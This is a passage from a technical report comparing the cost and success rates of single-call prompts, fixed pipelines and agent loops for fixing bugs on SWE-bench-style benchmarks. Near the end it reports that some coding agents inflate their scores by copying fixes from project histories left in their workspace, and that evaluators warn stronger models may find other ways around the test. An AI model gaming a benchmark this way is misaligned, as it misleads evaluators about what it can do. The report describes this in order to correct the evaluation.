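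The formula holds for repeated attempts only if every item has the same chance of success each time. Suppose instead that the single call can never fix half of the bugs and fixes each of the others 60% of the time. Its first-attempt success rate is still 30%, so its benchmark score is the same. But each later round fixes fewer bugs per dollar, because a growing share of the remaining bugs are ones it can never fix.

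| Invented figures | Bugs attempted | Cost | Bugs fixed | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 100 | $12.00 | 30 | $0.40 |
| Second round | 70 | $8.40 | 12 | $0.70 |
| Third round | 58 | $6.96 | 4.8 | $1.45 |
| Fourth round | 53.2 | $6.38 | 1.9 | $3.33 |

Four rounds fix about 49 bugs, but the formula predicts 76 because it assumes that attempts are independent. The chance that a given bug is impossible for the single call rises from 50% before the first attempt to 71% after one failure and 86% after two.

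Measured results look much more like this than like independent attempts. Opus 5.5 solved 56.5% of the robotics items per run, so three independent tries should have solved about 92% at least once, but they solved only 60.2%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of items in one try and 76.2% in five, compared with about 99% if the tries were independent. A weaker model, DeepSWE-preview, gained more from retrying, going from 34.4% to 52.9%, but still fell far short of the 88% expected from independent tries.

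Across all 15 runs of the five robotics setups, 83 items were always solved, 72 sometimes and 81 never. Retrying can only help with the 72 that were sometimes solved. Some of the 81 that were never solved may be impossible for any agent to solve because their tests are unfair.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define a model's "cost-of-pass" on a problem as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. This is the formula above without the checking cost. It is infinite if the model never solves the problem, so they also estimate what a qualified person would charge and assume that person always succeeds. For each problem, they use either the model's cost-of-pass or the person's fee, whichever is lower. When a model never solves a problem, the person's fee therefore goes into the average.

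This can make an expensive model the more economical choice. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, one attempt by OpenAI's o1 cost about $0.52, over 900 times as much as one by GPT-4o mini. But with the expert as a fallback, a correct answer cost $2.85 on average with o1 and $14.67 with GPT-4o mini, because o1 left far fewer problems to the expert. On two-digit addition, which nearly every model gets right, the cheapest models were the most economical.

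Erol and colleagues point out a flaw in their measure, cost-of-pass. A cheap model that guesses at random on four-option questions is right a quarter of the time, so its cost-of-pass is only four times the price of a guess. On a set of difficult science questions, guessing cost $0.0002 per correct answer, compared with $8.07 for the best real model. The calculation treats checking as free, which it is for a benchmark with an answer key. If someone had to spend $10 checking each guess, a correct answer would cost about $40. A cheap coding method that passes a lax test suite can look good for the same reason.

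### Failed runs often cost more

The c in the formula is the average cost over all attempts, and failed attempts often cost more than successful ones. *SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five harnesses (AutoCodeRover, OpenHands, SWE-agent, Agentless and Agentless-Mini). Each ran with three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B) on a random sample of 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

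With GPT-4o-mini, SWE-agent used an average of 8.9 million tokens on each bug it failed to solve and 1.9 million on each bug it solved. The second figure is rough because it comes from only five bugs. SWE-agent had a budget of $1 per bug, and GPT-4o-mini was cheap enough that a stuck agent could make almost 200 calls. Llama's input price was two and a half times as high, but the input for an average attempt cost only about $0.07 at list prices, compared with $1.22 for GPT-4o-mini, and Llama solved one more bug.

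Agentless, a fixed pipeline, makes about 80 calls per bug whether or not it fixes the bug. Its failures used only 7 to 46% more tokens than its successes, depending on the model. Very expensive failures are therefore mostly a problem for methods that let the model determine when to stop.

To see how this affects cost per solved item, let s be the average cost of a successful attempt and f that of a failed one. With free checking, the formula becomes

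s + f × (1 − p)/p

where (1 − p)/p is the number of failures for each success. At a 10% resolve rate, each solved bug carries the cost of nine failures. At 80%, it carries a quarter of one.

The biggest change newer models have made to this comparison is that failures add much less to the total cost. The best combination in SWE-Effi solved 48% of its bugs, while *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 80.8% of the full SWE-bench Verified. Failures still matter on harder or less familiar work, such as the robotics items, where Opus 5.5 fails about three times for every four successes.

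Failed runs are still expensive in more recent tests. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares seven harnesses on one software task and reports a median of 181,806 input tokens for failed runs and 81,510 for completed runs. This is partly because agents fail more often on hard bugs, which take longer anyway. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) shows this by comparing different agents on the same bug. Every agent's failed runs were longer overall, by 14 to 112%, but on bugs that only some agents solved, the successful agents took more steps. A long run alone is therefore a poor reason to expect failure.

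Researchers disagree about how to report the cost of failures. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* gives cost only for completed runs and lists failures separately, on the grounds that an average of the two describes neither. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) includes the tokens of failed runs in the total and divides by the number of solved tasks, because whoever deploys the agent pays for both. The second practice is the right one for choosing a method. If the invented agent's failures cost twice as much as its successes, a successful run costs $0.66, but a solved bug still costs $1.23 once failed runs are included.

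### Scoring success under a budget

Fan and colleagues also use scores that reward solving bugs with fewer resources. For each system, they plot the share of bugs solved against the resources used per bug, up to a cap, and measure the area under the curve. With a cap of 2 million tokens, a bug solved with 200,000 tokens earns 90% of the maximum credit, and one solved with 1.8 million earns only 10%. The other caps are $1, 30 minutes of local computing and 30 minutes of model time.

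The systems' ranking depended on which budget was considered. With Qwen3-32B, Agentless solved the most bugs (48%) and scored highest on tokens (46.7%) and money (47.1%). AutoCodeRover solved 38% but scored higher than Agentless on both time measures, 37.9% to 30.3% for local computing and 33.1% to 29.9% for model time. Agentless spent 728 seconds per bug on local work such as running tests, compared with 35 seconds for AutoCodeRover. A team short on time might prefer AutoCodeRover even though it solves fewer bugs.

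### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group as *AI Agents That Matter*, reports cost next to accuracy for nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. One program launched all the agents on rented machines, logged every model call and calculated costs using prices from a single date. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

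The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it in seven, though sometimes with low accuracy. Higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On one web-browsing benchmark, two model-harness pairs cost $171 and $1,577 but differed by two percentage points in accuracy.

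Measuring cost in tokens gave different results from measuring it in dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in only one, because its tokens were expensive. Dollar costs also go out of date. For example, the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

These models are all old now, but the pattern of a few good-value models and many dominated ones has persisted. *SWE Atlas* (2026) measures agents on answering questions about code and writing tests. Its frontier runs from Gemini 3 Flash (about $0.35 a task and 15% solved) through GPT-5.3 Codex ($1.15 and 35%) to GPT-5.4 ($1.90 and 40%). Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 cost more than GPT-5.4 and solved less. Moving from Flash to Codex costs about $4 for each extra task solved, and moving from Codex to GPT-5.4 costs about $15.

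### What distorts a comparison

Many published scores come from a single run. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models in two harnesses, with ten runs per configuration and 60,000 task attempts in all. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and a gap remained even with the deliberate randomness in the models' output turned off. A gain of two or three points in a single run may therefore be luck.

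Costs also vary from run to run. Hu and colleagues ran Claude Code three times on the same 200 bugs and paid $0.60, $0.53 and $0.52 per bug. Bai and colleagues found that the bugs with the highest average cost also varied most between runs, so a few of them can shift a benchmark's average.

Leaving out the caching discount, as the SWE-bench Verified Mini page does, makes agents look more expensive than they are. In the invented example, the agent would cost $5.40 per solved bug without caching instead of $1.23, while the single call would stay at $0.40. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting both the cost without the discount and what the provider would actually charge. Liu and Li (2026) note in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that even an accurate dollar figure applies only to one model version, pricing date and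 set of billing rules.

A new agent can also look better than it is if nobody has properly tested a simple alternative. *AI Agents That Matter* reran three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and compared them with a loop that calls GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until the code passes the example tests. The loop's accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than the loop, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. HumanEval is easy, and its exercises come with tests to check against, so the result may not carry over to fixing bugs in large codebases.

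Run limits can also distort comparisons. The Kimi K3 experiment first limited each run to 60 turns, which mostly cut off runs with brief task descriptions because those took more turns. The researchers then raised the limit to 120 turns, and 108 of the 112 interrupted runs succeeded. The lower limit would have made brief descriptions look much worse than they were.

Weak tests make low-scoring methods look better than they should. Suppose that, with either method, six of every 100 attempts pass the tests with a wrong fix. In the invented example, the single call then correctly fixes 24% of bugs and the agent 64%. The cost per solved bug rises by 25% for the single call, to $0.50, and by 9% for the agent, to $1.34. Tests can also be too strict, as some in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are. In Robo-SWE, 26 of the 236 items have tests that use a name missing from the item's report.

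Finally, two methods with the same resolve rate may have had different numbers of attempts. *FC-SWE* (2026), which trains a model to make better use of its failed attempts, lists the token use for each additional attempt on 500 items. The original model needed up to five attempts and 8.2 million tokens per item to solve 50%, while the retrained one needed two attempts and 3.2 million. Reaching 60% took the original model ten attempts and 13.6 million tokens. Reporting only the 50% would hide that the original model used more than two and a half times as many tokens. Giving every method the same number of attempts doesn't solve this, because one attempt can use far more tokens than another. It is fairer to give each method the same spending limit. The token counts in *FC-SWE* also stop at the first successful attempt, and a team can stop there only if its own checker recognises a correct fix.

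## Can one call or a fixed pipeline fix bugs in a large codebase as well as an agent?

In 2024 a fixed pipeline repaired more bugs than any open-source agent, and in 2025 one very long prompt did about as well as an agent running on the same model. Agents now score far higher than either did, and some cost only a few cents per bug. But newer models account for much of that rise, and recent benchmarks rarely test those models without an agent loop, so it is unclear how much better agents are than simpler methods using the same model.

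Much of the work of fixing a bug in a large codebase is finding the fault. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of work on fixing reported bugs, notes that the relevant code is often spread across many files, the report may not explain the root cause, and a patch must suit the whole project. Pipelines, long prompts and agents are different ways of giving the model the relevant code.

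### Agentless, a pipeline that beat the agents of 2024

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked in *Agentless* whether fixing bugs in a large codebase requires an agent. They doubted that the models of the time could choose their own steps well. Over 30 or 40 steps, a model might misuse a tool, get lost among the many possible actions or fail to notice its own mistake. In their pipeline, Agentless, the model doesn't choose the steps. The pipeline always finds the places to edit, then writes patches, then tests them.

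The search narrows in stages. The model first sees the bug report and a list of the project's files and folders, without any code, and names the files most likely to need changes. A separate program looks for files whose text resembles the report, and Agentless combines the two lists and keeps three files. The model then sees an outline of the class and function headings in those files and picks the ones to examine. Finally, it reads the code and marks the places to edit. It does this last step four times, because it may find in one attempt a place that it missed in another.

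The model then writes ten patches for each of the four sets of places, 40 in all. Each patch contains only the lines to remove and their replacements, so the model doesn't have to rewrite whole files. To choose among the patches, Agentless has the model write 40 candidate tests that try to reproduce the bug. It runs one of these along with the project's existing tests, then submits the most common patch among those that did best. The 40 patches and 40 tests explain why Agentless made about 80 calls per bug in the SWE-Effi experiments.

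Xia and colleagues ran Agentless on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-item subset of SWE-bench, and compared its results with those published for other systems. The last column shows the cost per attempt divided by the resolve rate.

| System | Design | Model | Resolve rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search plus one prompt | Single call | Claude 3 Opus | 4.3% | $0.25 | $5.77 |
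| SWE-agent | Agent | GPT-4o | 18.3% | $2.53 | $13.80 |
| Moatless | Agent | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 | $0.57 |
| Agentless | Fixed pipeline | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 | $2.19 |

Agentless scored highest among open-source systems, but eight closed systems scored higher, the best at 43.0%. SWE-agent, using the same model, cost over three times as much and solved just over half as many bugs. Moatless, another agent, cost a fifth as much as Agentless and solved about three-quarters as many bugs, so it had the lowest cost per solved bug of the three.

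In the single-call setup, a text search picked the files and the model had to write the whole patch in one answer. With Claude 3 Opus, the patches changed the right file for 57% of the bugs but fixed only 4.3%, so finding the file was not the main obstacle.

At each stage of its search, Agentless missed the code that needed editing for some bugs. The files it picked included the places the developers had edited for 81.7% of bugs. This fell to 58.3% after it picked classes and functions, and to about 50% for any one set of edit locations it marked. These figures are not strict limits on how many bugs it can fix, because a patch elsewhere in the code can sometimes fix the same bug. But a later stage cannot recover code that an earlier one dropped. *PatchPilot* (2025), which describes another bug-fixing system, makes the similar objection that Agentless cannot revise its idea of the cause if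 every patch fails the tests.

Xia and colleagues also sorted the bug reports by how much they revealed about the bug's location. About half named the file to edit. Agentless kept up with the leading closed systems when the report named a location, included an error trace or contained a useful search keyword. It fell behind when the report gave no clue, as in Goedecke's example of invoices that are sometimes off by a cent. Such reports are common. Chen, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* that 35.2% of the reports in SWE-bench Verified and 41.2% of those in SWE-bench Pro name neither the faulty file nor the faulty function.

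### The pipeline as a way to train models

OpenAI used Agentless, a fixed pipeline, to report the coding scores of GPT-4o and o1. With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 38.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 23.2% for SWE-agent. This advantage disappeared as models got better at using tools. With the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Agentless-style pipeline scored 50.8% by choosing from 40 patches, while SWE-agent scored 49.0% with one attempt. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, scored 72.7% as an agent.

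Those last figures come from *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also used the pipeline for training. Training an agent by trial and error is hard because a run can last a hundred steps and the only feedback is whether the final patch passes. Each step of a pipeline, by contrast, is a single question whose answer a program can check. The team, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, therefore trained a 72-billion-parameter model on the pipeline's separate jobs, which were to find the right files, write a fix, and write a test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

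Kimi-Dev, run as a pipeline with 40 patches and 40 tests per bug, resolved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, the best score for any pipeline at the time. With one patch and one test, it resolved 48.0%. After further training on 5,016 recorded runs of SWE-agent, it resolved 48.6% as an agent in one attempt. One pass through the pipeline therefore did about as well as one agent run, and generating and testing many candidates added the other 12 points.

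The agent had more room to improve. At least one of its ten attempts succeeded on 74.0% of the bugs, while the pipeline needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. Because of the pipeline training, Kimi-Dev needed only about 8 million tokens of recorded agent runs to match the original model, Qwen2.5-72B, trained on about 400 million. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of reasoning models, also used a simplified version of Agentless in training, with fewer search stages.

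### Putting the whole codebase into one prompt

In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) question why a model should search a codebase, since a bug-fixing program, unlike a robot in an unfamiliar room, has access to everything from the start. They cite an estimate that 98% of GitHub projects would fit into a 2-million-token context window, which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had. Their method, DirectSolve, gives the model the codebase and the bug report together and asks for the fix.

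The projects in SWE-bench Verified are larger than most, and only 21% of its items fit in the prompt. When the team removed comments, documentation, tests and files in other programming languages, 85% fit. For the rest, the model ranked files based on their names, and the program then added them to the prompt in that order until it was full. The team instructed the model to restate the relevant code, reason step by step, and write the change by quoting the lines to replace, as Agentless does.

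The table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified. CodeAct is the agent in the OpenHands harness.

| Method | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectSolve (whole codebase in the prompt) | 38.0% | 50.8% | not possible |
| SelectSolve (Gemini 1.5 Pro picks files, another call writes the fix) | 39.2% | not run | 48.6% |
| Agentless | 32.0% | 47.8% | 45.2% |
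| CodeAct | 18.8% | 46.4% | 58.0% |

Jiang and colleagues selected each DirectSolve patch from eight candidates using generated tests, the project's own tests and a majority vote, so DirectSolve is not quite a single call. Agentless also had eight candidates per bug in this experiment, so those two rows are comparable, but CodeAct had only one run per bug. They also measured single answers without selection on 100 random items. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 51%. Apart from the ranking step for the largest projects, these are single-call results, and they are much better than the 4.3% of a year earlier.

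CodeAct's score of 18.8% may be low partly because of a compatibility problem. Agentless scored 11.0% when the team first ran it on Gemini 1.5 Pro, because the pipeline couldn't parse the model's answers properly. Adapting the pipeline to the model raised the score to 32.0%, but the team made no such changes to CodeAct. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between DirectSolve and CodeAct shrank to 4.4 points, which could be chance on 500 items.

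Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest coding model in the experiment, couldn't fit a whole codebase in its context window, so in SelectSolve, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the code and picked six files, and Claude wrote the fix from those. This beat Agentless by 3.4 percentage points but trailed CodeAct by 9.4. Even with the right patch always chosen from its eight attempts, SelectSolve would have solved 59.2%, barely more than CodeAct solved in one run. A single prompt therefore matched an agent built on Gemini, but a model that worked well with tools did much better in an agent loop. However, the CodeAct scores for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from other teams' reports.

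The long prompt, DirectSolve, was also the most expensive method, at an average of $2.60 per bug, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. If those averages hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each solved bug cost $5.12 with DirectSolve, $1.88 with CodeAct and $0.52 with Agentless. Adding a $10 review of every attempt narrows the gap but keeps the same order, with each solved bug costing $24.80 for DirectSolve, $23.43 for CodeAct and $21.44 for Agentless.

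Caching could cut DirectSolve's cost to about $0.73 when a team asks many questions about one codebase, because only the first is charged at full price. Jiang and colleagues point out that this saving is hard to get on SWE-bench Verified, because its items mostly use slightly different versions of each project. A working team has the same problem to some extent, because its code changes daily.

### A later test in which long prompts failed

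Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. They ran GPT-5-nano on 100 items from SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which the model works only through shell commands, and it solved 31%. They then asked for each fix in one answer, using 64,000-token prompts that contained the files that needed changes, padded with other code from the project. GPT-5-nano solved none, and Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7%. Because every prompt included the right files, a failure to find them can't explain these results.

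The patch format probably explains much of it. The models had to write a standard diff, in which a header above each change gives line numbers and line counts. If those are wrong, the patch won't apply, even if the new code is correct. Raju and colleagues found that many patches had wrong line numbers and that others named files that don't exist. These mistakes affect an agent much less, because it edits the file with a command, sees an error message if the command fails, and tries again. The single-call method that did poorly in the Agentless comparison also made the model write the patch file itself.

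DirectSolve's prompts were much longer, up to about a million tokens, and still worked for fairly weak models. On 100 items, with no selection among answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 24% and MiniMax-Text-01 solved 15%. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain a score of zero at 64,000 tokens. The difference more likely comes from DirectSolve's quoting format, its instructions to the model, or the models themselves. Raju and colleagues did not test a shorter prompt or a more forgiving format, so their experiment cannot separate these causes.

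Both of their single-call models were also small. Only GPT-5-nano allows a direct comparison, because they never ran Qwen3-Coder as an agent. They used a different Qwen model for that, Qwen3-32B, which solved 15.2%. GPT-5-nano's single-call attempts failed largely for procedural reasons.

They also cite a result for a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 22% of LongSWE-bench, a similar test, from one long prompt, compared with its 51% with DirectSolve. The two tests use different problems, and the wording of the prompt can make a difference of this size. When Jiang and colleagues dropped the instruction to reason in steps, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 32% to 9%.

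Long prompts reduce accuracy somewhat. In DirectSolve, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% when the files to edit came first in the prompt, 26% when they came last and 28% when they were in a random place. Removing comments and other text from the code raised the score from 27% to 32%. These differences are small for a sample of 100, but they are all consistent with a penalty for long prompts. A team that uses a single call should include few files, put those most likely to need edits first, and let the model quote the lines it will change.

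### Other languages and other jobs

Most of this evidence concerns bugs in Python projects. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,794 tasks built from 28 projects in Python, Java and C++. The tasks are fixing bugs, writing tests, correcting faulty patches in response to a reviewer's comments, and cleaning up code that breaks style rules. The paper compares SWE-agent with Aider, which works roughly as a fixed pipeline, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for both.

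| Task | SWE-agent | Aider |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to review, Python | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| Responding to review, Java | 31.6% | 25.3% |
| Responding to review, C++ | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| Fixing bugs, C++ | 8.0% | 1.8% |

SWE-agent did better on most combinations of language and task. The gap was smallest in Python, at least when responding to review. This fits the pattern in Agentless, since the reviewer's comments and the faulty patch already show where to look, so an agent has less to find.

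In C++, Aider scored between a fifth and a third as much as SWE-agent on all four kinds of task. Sonwane and colleagues suggest that C++ work needs repeated compiling and running, which a pipeline does poorly. The average reference fix is also much larger in C++, adding 181 lines compared with 17 in Python. But these ratios are based on few solved tasks. SWE-agent solved six of the 44 C++ review tasks (13.6%) and Aider solved two (4.5%). In C++ bug fixing, SWE-agent solved nine of 112 tasks and Aider solved two, so both failed on more than 90% of the bugs. SWE-agent's lead is plausible, but its size could easily be different in a larger sample.

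Agents struggled to write tests in every language. OmniCode accepts a test only if it passes on the correct fix and fails on several plausible wrong ones. With SWE-agent, the best of five models wrote accepted tests for 25.0% of the C++ tasks, and none did better in Python or Java.

A spending limit can also make an agent look less capable than it is. SWE-agent had $2 per task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five models on Python, often spent it all on harder code before submitting anything. It produced a patch for only 27.5% of the Java bugs and solved 15.6%, half as many as the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1. Its Java patches were right 56.7% of the time, but that rate probably overstates its ability because the bugs it finished within budget were likely the easier ones. A team with a tight limit per bug may do better with a cheaper model than with a more capable one.

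### What an elaborate harness adds to the search

*ContextBench* (2026) measures how well systems find relevant code. For 1,136 bug reports and requests from 66 projects, experienced developers marked the code that somebody would need to see to write the fix. The researchers recorded which code each system looked at. They favoured items that few agents had solved and whose fixes touch several distant files, so the set should suit agents. All five systems in the table used GPT-5 on a 500-item subset. "Found" is the share of the needed functions and classes that the system looked at.

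| System | How it searches | Found | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Fixed stages | 33% | 45.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Plain shell commands | 65% | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | Special search and editing tools | 63% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special search and editing tools | 51% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | A map of links between parts of the code | 65% | 51.2% |

The agents found far more of the needed code than Agentless did, but this made little difference to how many bugs were fixed. The resolve rates span six points, and each has a margin of error of about four. One reason may be that agents don't use all the code they find. In tests of mini-SWE-agent with four models, the agent always left out some of the relevant code it had read when it wrote the patch. It left out the most with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2, the two models that solved the fewest items.

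Specialized search tools did little better than shell commands. Mini-SWE-agent, which uses shell commands, found as large a share of the needed functions as Prometheus and read less irrelevant code. Changing the model mattered more, with mini-SWE-agent's resolve rate ranging from 36.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhang and colleagues found similar results on tasks that involve speeding up slow software. This is a reason to start with a simple harness.

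### Agents in late 2026

Digital Applied (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, compared with 58.0% for CodeAct with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. The benchmark has known faults, including solutions that models saw in training, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model fixes new bugs. The cost figures are more useful, because an agent's steps still cost money even when the model has memorised the fix. Chen and colleagues give scores and average costs for several agents in 2026.

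| Benchmark | Harness and model | Resolve rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | $0.05 | $0.09 |
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | $0.07 | $0.09 |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | not published | unknown |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Code, GPT-5.4 | 61.1% | $2.67 | $4.37 |
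| SWE-bench Pro | iCAT-agent, GPT-5.4 | 67.4% | $1.49 | $2.21 |

An agent at $0.07 costs less than Agentless did in either 2024 or 2025, so pipelines are no longer always the cheaper option. A single call to MiniMax M2.5 would cost even less, but it could save at most seven cents. Even if that call were free and fixed half of the bugs, by the cost formula the agent would still be cheaper per solved bug whenever a check costs more than about 14 cents, or eight seconds of an engineer's time at $60 an hour.

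A cheaper method would be worth having for harder items, such as those in SWE-bench Pro, if it worked. The agents that Chen and colleagues priced on that benchmark cost between one and three dollars per item. The cheapest GPT-5.4 system with a published cost in the table is iCAT-agent, which divides the work among several agents. The table comes from the team that built iCAT-agent.

The data company Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the tasks in Snorkel's newer benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, with one attempt at each. Output cost ranged from $0.53 for GPT-5.5 to $3.43 for Claude Opus 4.8.

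Some agents also score higher because they copy fixes from project histories, the problem that led Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-bench Pro. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the original SWE-agent setup leaves a project's full history in the folder where the agent works. The center removed the history and blocked access to GitHub for its own runs, but warns that stronger models might find other ways around the test. A single call can copy a fix only if the model remembers it from training, so comparing its score with that of an agent with access to the history would overstate what the loop adds.

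No published score shows how well a current leading model would fix bugs from one prompt. DirectSolve is the best evidence, but its strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from early 2025. The newest matched comparison, by Raju and colleagues, used GPT-5-nano, a small model. A fair test would give one leading model the files it needs and a patch format that tolerates small errors, then run the same model as an agent on the same bugs, with the project history removed. Until someone runs that test, a team can assume that a single call will do reasonably well on small fixes in known files, and should test other kinds of fixes on its own bugs.

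The case for a single call is weaker in principle for work that takes hours. DirectSolve relies on the model having everything it needs at the start. The source code is available then, but compiler errors, failing test output and the running time of a slow function don't exist until somebody compiles or runs the code. The long tasks in Terminal-Bench, such as building a large program from source, depend on such results at nearly every step.

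Writing new software in one call is also difficult because the answer can be very long. For a benchmark called CLI-Tool-Bench, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents build 94 command-line tools from an empty folder, with no limit on the number of turns. The human-written originals of the easiest 40 average 636 lines, which one answer could hold, but those of the hardest 33 average about 18,500. At roughly ten tokens a line, a single call would have to write about 185,000 tokens of code without compiling any of it. Even the best agent succeeded on only 43.8% of the tests, and agents that used more tokens didn't reliably do better, partly because many of those tokens went to unsuccessful debugging.

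## How much of the gain comes from running code and trying again?

Unlike a single call, an agent can fetch code that the prompt left out, run the code to see what happens, and try again after a failure. Fetching matters most when nobody knows where the bug is. The benefits of running code and trying again are hard to separate, because an agent that runs a test, sees it fail and edits the code again has gained both evidence and another attempt.

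A team can get extra attempts without an agent by sending the same prompt several times. Comparing an agent with just one call therefore credits the loop of running code and trying again with gains that repetition alone might have brought. A fair test of the loop compares the agent with as many independent answers to the same prompt as the agent's whole budget allows.

### Seven calls for the price of one agent run

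If one call succeeds with probability p, then k independent calls all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the invented example, seven single calls cost $0.84, two cents less than one agent run. Each call fixes 30% of bugs, so the chance that at least one of the seven fixes the bug is 1 − 0.7^7, or 92%. The agent fixes 70%, so on this arithmetic the team should never use the agent.

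The arithmetic assumes that the tries are independent, but real ones aren't. If a call fails because the prompt lacks the right file, the next call will probably fail for the same reason. In the earlier variant of the example, where half of the bugs are impossible for the single call to fix, seven calls fix only 50% of the bugs.

It also assumes that something can pick out the right answer. Without a checker, choosing one of the seven answers at random is right 30% of the time, the same as with one call. *SWE-Replay* (2026) cites earlier work in which several samples from a small model often covered more problems than one answer from a larger model, but a problem counted as covered if any of the samples was correct.

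A lax checker causes a different problem, because each retry gives a wrong patch another chance to pass. Suppose again that 24 of every 100 single calls give a correct fix and another 6 give a wrong one that passes the tests. If the team stops at the first answer that passes, seven tries produce a passing patch for 92% of bugs, but a fifth of those patches are wrong. That leaves correct fixes for 73% of bugs and wrong ones for 18%, compared with 6% wrong after one call.

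### Five attempts, with and without the tests

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the checker matters. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each attempt was an agent run, so the experiment measures the value of extra attempts on top of a loop. The five runs were separate in one setup, and in the other each run started from a summary of the previous one.

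| Average of three models | No access to the tests | Access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate runs | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five runs in sequence | 69.3% | 87.1% |

Having the model choose the best of its own five attempts without the tests added about 4 points. Using the tests to choose from the same five attempts added about 14. Five independent attempts, each with a 67.6% success rate, would have solved 99.6% of the tasks, so the attempts were far from independent.

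Building on the previous attempt helped only when the agent learned whether that attempt had worked. When agents saw test results, sequential runs beat separate runs for all three models. GPT-5.4 without test results scored slightly lower after four rounds of revising its own work (73.0%) than after one run (75.3%). The experiment used the same tests that produce the benchmark's scores, so a team whose own tests miss some errors should expect scores below 82% or 87%.

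### Repair the failed attempt or start again

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) is the standard equal-budget study of this question. In self-repair, a model writes a program, sees which test it fails, explains the error and writes a corrected version. The study tested this with Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short Python problems that came with tests. It compared the pass rate of each repair setup with the pass rate of the same number of independent programs from the same model.

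Running code and repairing it brought modest gains, and sometimes none. On programming-contest and interview problems, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as independent sampling when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, but 0.97 times as well when it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs on each. Writing more programs makes it more likely that one is close to correct, while repeated repairs of one bad program often fail to fix it.

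Explaining the error was the weak step. When GPT-4 repaired programs using its own explanations, 33.3% of the repairs passed, compared with 52.6% when it used explanations from human programmers. Nobody recorded how long the programmers took, but at $60 an hour, five minutes of an engineer's time costs $5, or nearly as much as six of the hypothetical agent runs.

Later work has mostly confirmed this result for small models. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters up to eight retries on 378 basic Python problems. Some retries started afresh from the original prompt. Others included the failed program, along with either a bare notice that it was wrong or the test output. For the smallest model, repair with test output scored 12.2 points higher than no retries, but fresh retries scored another 6.1 points higher and used half as many output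 tokens.

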